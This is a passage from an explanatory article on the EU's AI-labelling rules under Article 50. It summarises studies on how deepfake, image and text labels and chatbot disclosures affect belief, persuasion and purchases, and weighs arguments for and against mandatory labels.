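Those rules vary. Instagram requires users to label realistic AI video and audio but not images, and X does not require them to label anything. The DSA also requires platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database. But Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter it for labelling decisions on these four platforms, so for now outsiders have to check by hand.

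### What labels do to belief

Labels on deepfakes disclose how the images were made, and legislators hope this will stop viewers from believing false claims. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this by showing 24 social media posts, each with a claim and an image, to 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Half of the images were AI-generated, and half of the claims were false. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on every AI image, and a third saw labelling that was wrong a third of the time.

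Labels helped a little. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not, which is about one extra correct answer in 36. But those who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. The researchers measured how well people told true claims from false ones as

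d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of true claims that a person accepts, F is the share of false claims that they accept, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who guesses scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a small drop that only just reached statistical significance.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people treated the label as a verdict on the claim instead of thinking harder about it. In support of this, people in the group with faulty labels relied on the labels even when AI images lacked them. The loss of belief in true claims may matter less in practice for now, since the researchers found too few real examples of true posts with AI images and had to create them by rewriting the captions of false ones. The problem will grow if news outlets begin to illustrate ordinary stories with AI.

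Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked more closely at content without a label. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with AI images and six with real photographs, and asked whether the events had taken place. For two of the three groups, they labelled three of the AI images as either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Each label lowered belief in the image by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. The wording made no difference, which again suggests that people take any label as a general warning.

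Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019 on the same scale. The rise was significant for real photographs but not for AI images, although the sample was too small to be conclusive. Trusting a real photograph more becomes a mistake when its caption is false, which is the case Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint on two experiments with 11,044 people, also reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

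Platforms now label only some deepfakes, but the German figures suggest that this is better than labelling none. If a third of deepfakes carry a label, as in the audit, belief would fall by 0.09 for that third and rise by at most about 0.02 for the rest, so average belief in deepfakes would still drop by roughly 0.02. The two effects would cancel out only if platforms labelled about one deepfake in six. This calculation generously assumes that people notice labels in a real feed as they do in a survey, and it leaves out false captions under real photographs.

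Deepfake videos can still influence people who know they are fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky report three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. The videos showed an invented person confessing to taking a bribe or, in the third experiment, an invented vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. In the second experiment, 86.5% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning judged the man guilty because of the video. A warning beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake reduced the share to 47.1%. In the third experiment, the share fell from 87.5% to 56.0%.

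This benefit is far larger than in the studies of images, but about half of the people still relied on a confession that never happened. Even among participants who had seen a warning and accepted that the video was fake, 45% still relied on it in the second experiment and 50% in the third. These results call for some caution because the whole story was fiction, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have treated the video as a scene in the story rather than as evidence. Also, only 34 to 75 people watched the deepfake in each condition. Still, the result suggests that a label would help the bank's chief executive without fully clearing his name.

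A false warning also does damage. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the genuine video of the bribe was a deepfake, the share who judged the man guilty based on the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A politician caught on camera could exploit the same doubt.

Findings on labelling text conflict. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, with a label naming an AI or a human expert as the author, or with no label. The messages shifted their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels did not change how much the messages persuaded people or how accurate people thought they were. By contrast, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that a representative sample of British adults trusted a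 news article less when it was labelled. Lin and Zhang had 433 people rate science posts and found that disclosure made correct posts seem less credible and false posts more credible.

If the text rule in Article 50 is meant to protect readers from manipulation, it therefore has weaker support than the deepfake rule. It is easier to defend on the ground that readers are entitled to the disclosure, whether or not it changes their minds.

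### Telling customers that they are talking to a machine

Disclosing that a chatbot is a machine can change what people do as well as what they believe. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) ran a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls from either a bot or a person. Bots that did not disclose they were bots sold as much as proficient salespeople. When the bot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers became curt and thought the bot less knowledgeable and empathetic, although its abilities had not changed.

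One can read this as a success, since the Commission wanted people to be able to step back from a machine, and these customers did. But they may also have turned down offers they would otherwise have liked. Either way, a company with that much to lose has a strong reason to make its announcement as forgettable as it can. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing later in the conversation reduced the effect, but Article 50 rules this out by requiring notice at the first interaction at the latest. The effect was also smaller among customers who had experience with AI. Many more people have used chatbots since 2019, so the drop is probably smaller today.

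The American experiment on policy messages points to a limit of such notices. They may make people less willing to buy from a machine without making the machine less persuasive. However, the experiment used single written messages, and the effect may differ in a conversation where the bot can answer objections.

None of these studies tested a notice that software is scoring a caller's emotions. Such a notice could have quite different effects, because the caller may speak more guardedly or hang up. It is also much harder to check whether the notice is given. Anyone can look for a label on a public video, but Budapest Bank's customers could not have discovered its software themselves.

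### Whether the rules are worth having

Bonk (2026), in *EU will mandate labels on authentic-looking AI content starting August 2*, quotes a supporter who calls the rules a matter of "democracy protection" as well as consumer protection. Rijsbosch and colleagues are also fairly hopeful. They argue that platforms already provide transparency on a large scale and could improve it with methods that at least one competitor uses, such as keeping marks in files and showing every label on the post itself. The public seems to agree with the aim, since 75.7% of participants in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues wanted AI labels on real platforms.

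Experts warn that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement, according to Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026). The upload tests support this warning, at least for the period before the December deadline. Creators may also have little reason to cooperate. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels reduced people's stated willingness to share a post by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations, which is useful against misinformation but hurts honest creators who depend on shares.

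Others object that the marks carry a stigma. Techdirt's headline *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) compares them to a badge of shame. It appeared when many people were upset about Anthropic's text watermarking. The objection has some merit for visible labels, which make people doubt true claims as well as false ones, but less for watermarks, which readers never see unless they run a detector.

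Few of the researchers want to abandon labels, but they do not think labels are enough. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* recommends that policymakers also consider media literacy and ways to limit how widely platforms spread AI content. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest certifying authentic material too, as YouTube does with a "Captured with a camera" notice when a video's metadata supports it. Pawelczyk and colleagues think certification might remedy misplaced trust in unlabelled posts, because an earlier study of fact-checking found that "verified" labels on some headlines removed the undeserved trust in those without any label. However, someone could still put a false caption under a real photograph that carries a camera notice, and viewers might take the notice as a guarantee that the caption is true.
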